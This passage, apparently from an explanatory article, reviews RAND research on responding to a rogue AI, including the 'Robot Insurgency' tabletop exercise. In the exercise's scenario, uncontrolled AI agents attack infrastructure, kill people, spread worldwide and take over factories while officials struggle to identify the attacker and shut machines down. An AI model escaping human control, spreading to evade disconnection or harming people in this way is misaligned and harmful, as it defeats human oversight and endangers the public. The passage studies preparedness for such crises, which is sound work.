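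He concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, which makes preventing such a crisis all the more important. Much of that conclusion follows from his starting assumptions. He repeatedly discounts an option because a very clever AI might get around it, which is reasonable in planning for the worst but doesn't measure how often an AI would. The study gives little reason to doubt that people could stop a less capable AI, or one that still depended on them. It also shows that countries that had agreed on a response in advance could carry out many local shutdowns at once instead of relying on one country's drastic measure.

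### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also tested how people might make such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Vermeer was one of the organizers. The participants played senior US officials advising the president, while a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation.

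Each run had between 11 and 14 participants, for a total of 50 places. Current or former government officials filled 17 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. The number of officials ranged from only one in the third group to all the participants in the fourth.

In the first half, the participants learned that a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread through computer systems worldwide, and were now taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

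The participants' advice in the first half depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

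Some invented numbers show why they wanted so badly to identify the attacker. Suppose officials can either mobilize against China or cooperate with it, and the damage depends on who attacked:

| | The attacker is a rogue AI | The attacker is China |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with China | 10 units of damage | 60 units |
| Mobilize against China | 100 units | 30 units |

If they think there is a 25% chance that the attacker is an AI and a 75% chance that it is China, either choice leads to an average of 47.5 units of damage. If they could find out which it is before choosing, the average would fall to 25. Finding out would help less if it took a week and the AI kept spreading in the meantime.

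The participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The attack on Hugging Face supports this approach, because the company shut the agents out before it knew whose they were.

In every run, participants doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown of robots and other connected machines. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, whom to call, or what to unplug first. Many of the robots might also have come from foreign manufacturers. Some participants wanted physical switches built into the machines, in case an attacker had taken over the software. In one run, participants noted that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they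 needed to coordinate a response.

Many participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence for the disconnection claim, because Smith and colleagues had written the AI's worldwide spread into the scenario. The difficulty of identifying the attacker is a stronger finding because it depends much less on what the AI can do, and an ordinary criminal group could create the same confusion.

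The four runs also can't show what caused any differences between them, because each had a different group and the organizers made small changes to the scenario along the way. They plan further runs that could give participants a quick way to identify the attacker, or better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the first four would give some idea of how much each improvement helps. To learn whether the AI's capability matters, they would also have to run the same crisis with a different AI, such as one that can't find new computers once people begin to disconnect the old ones.
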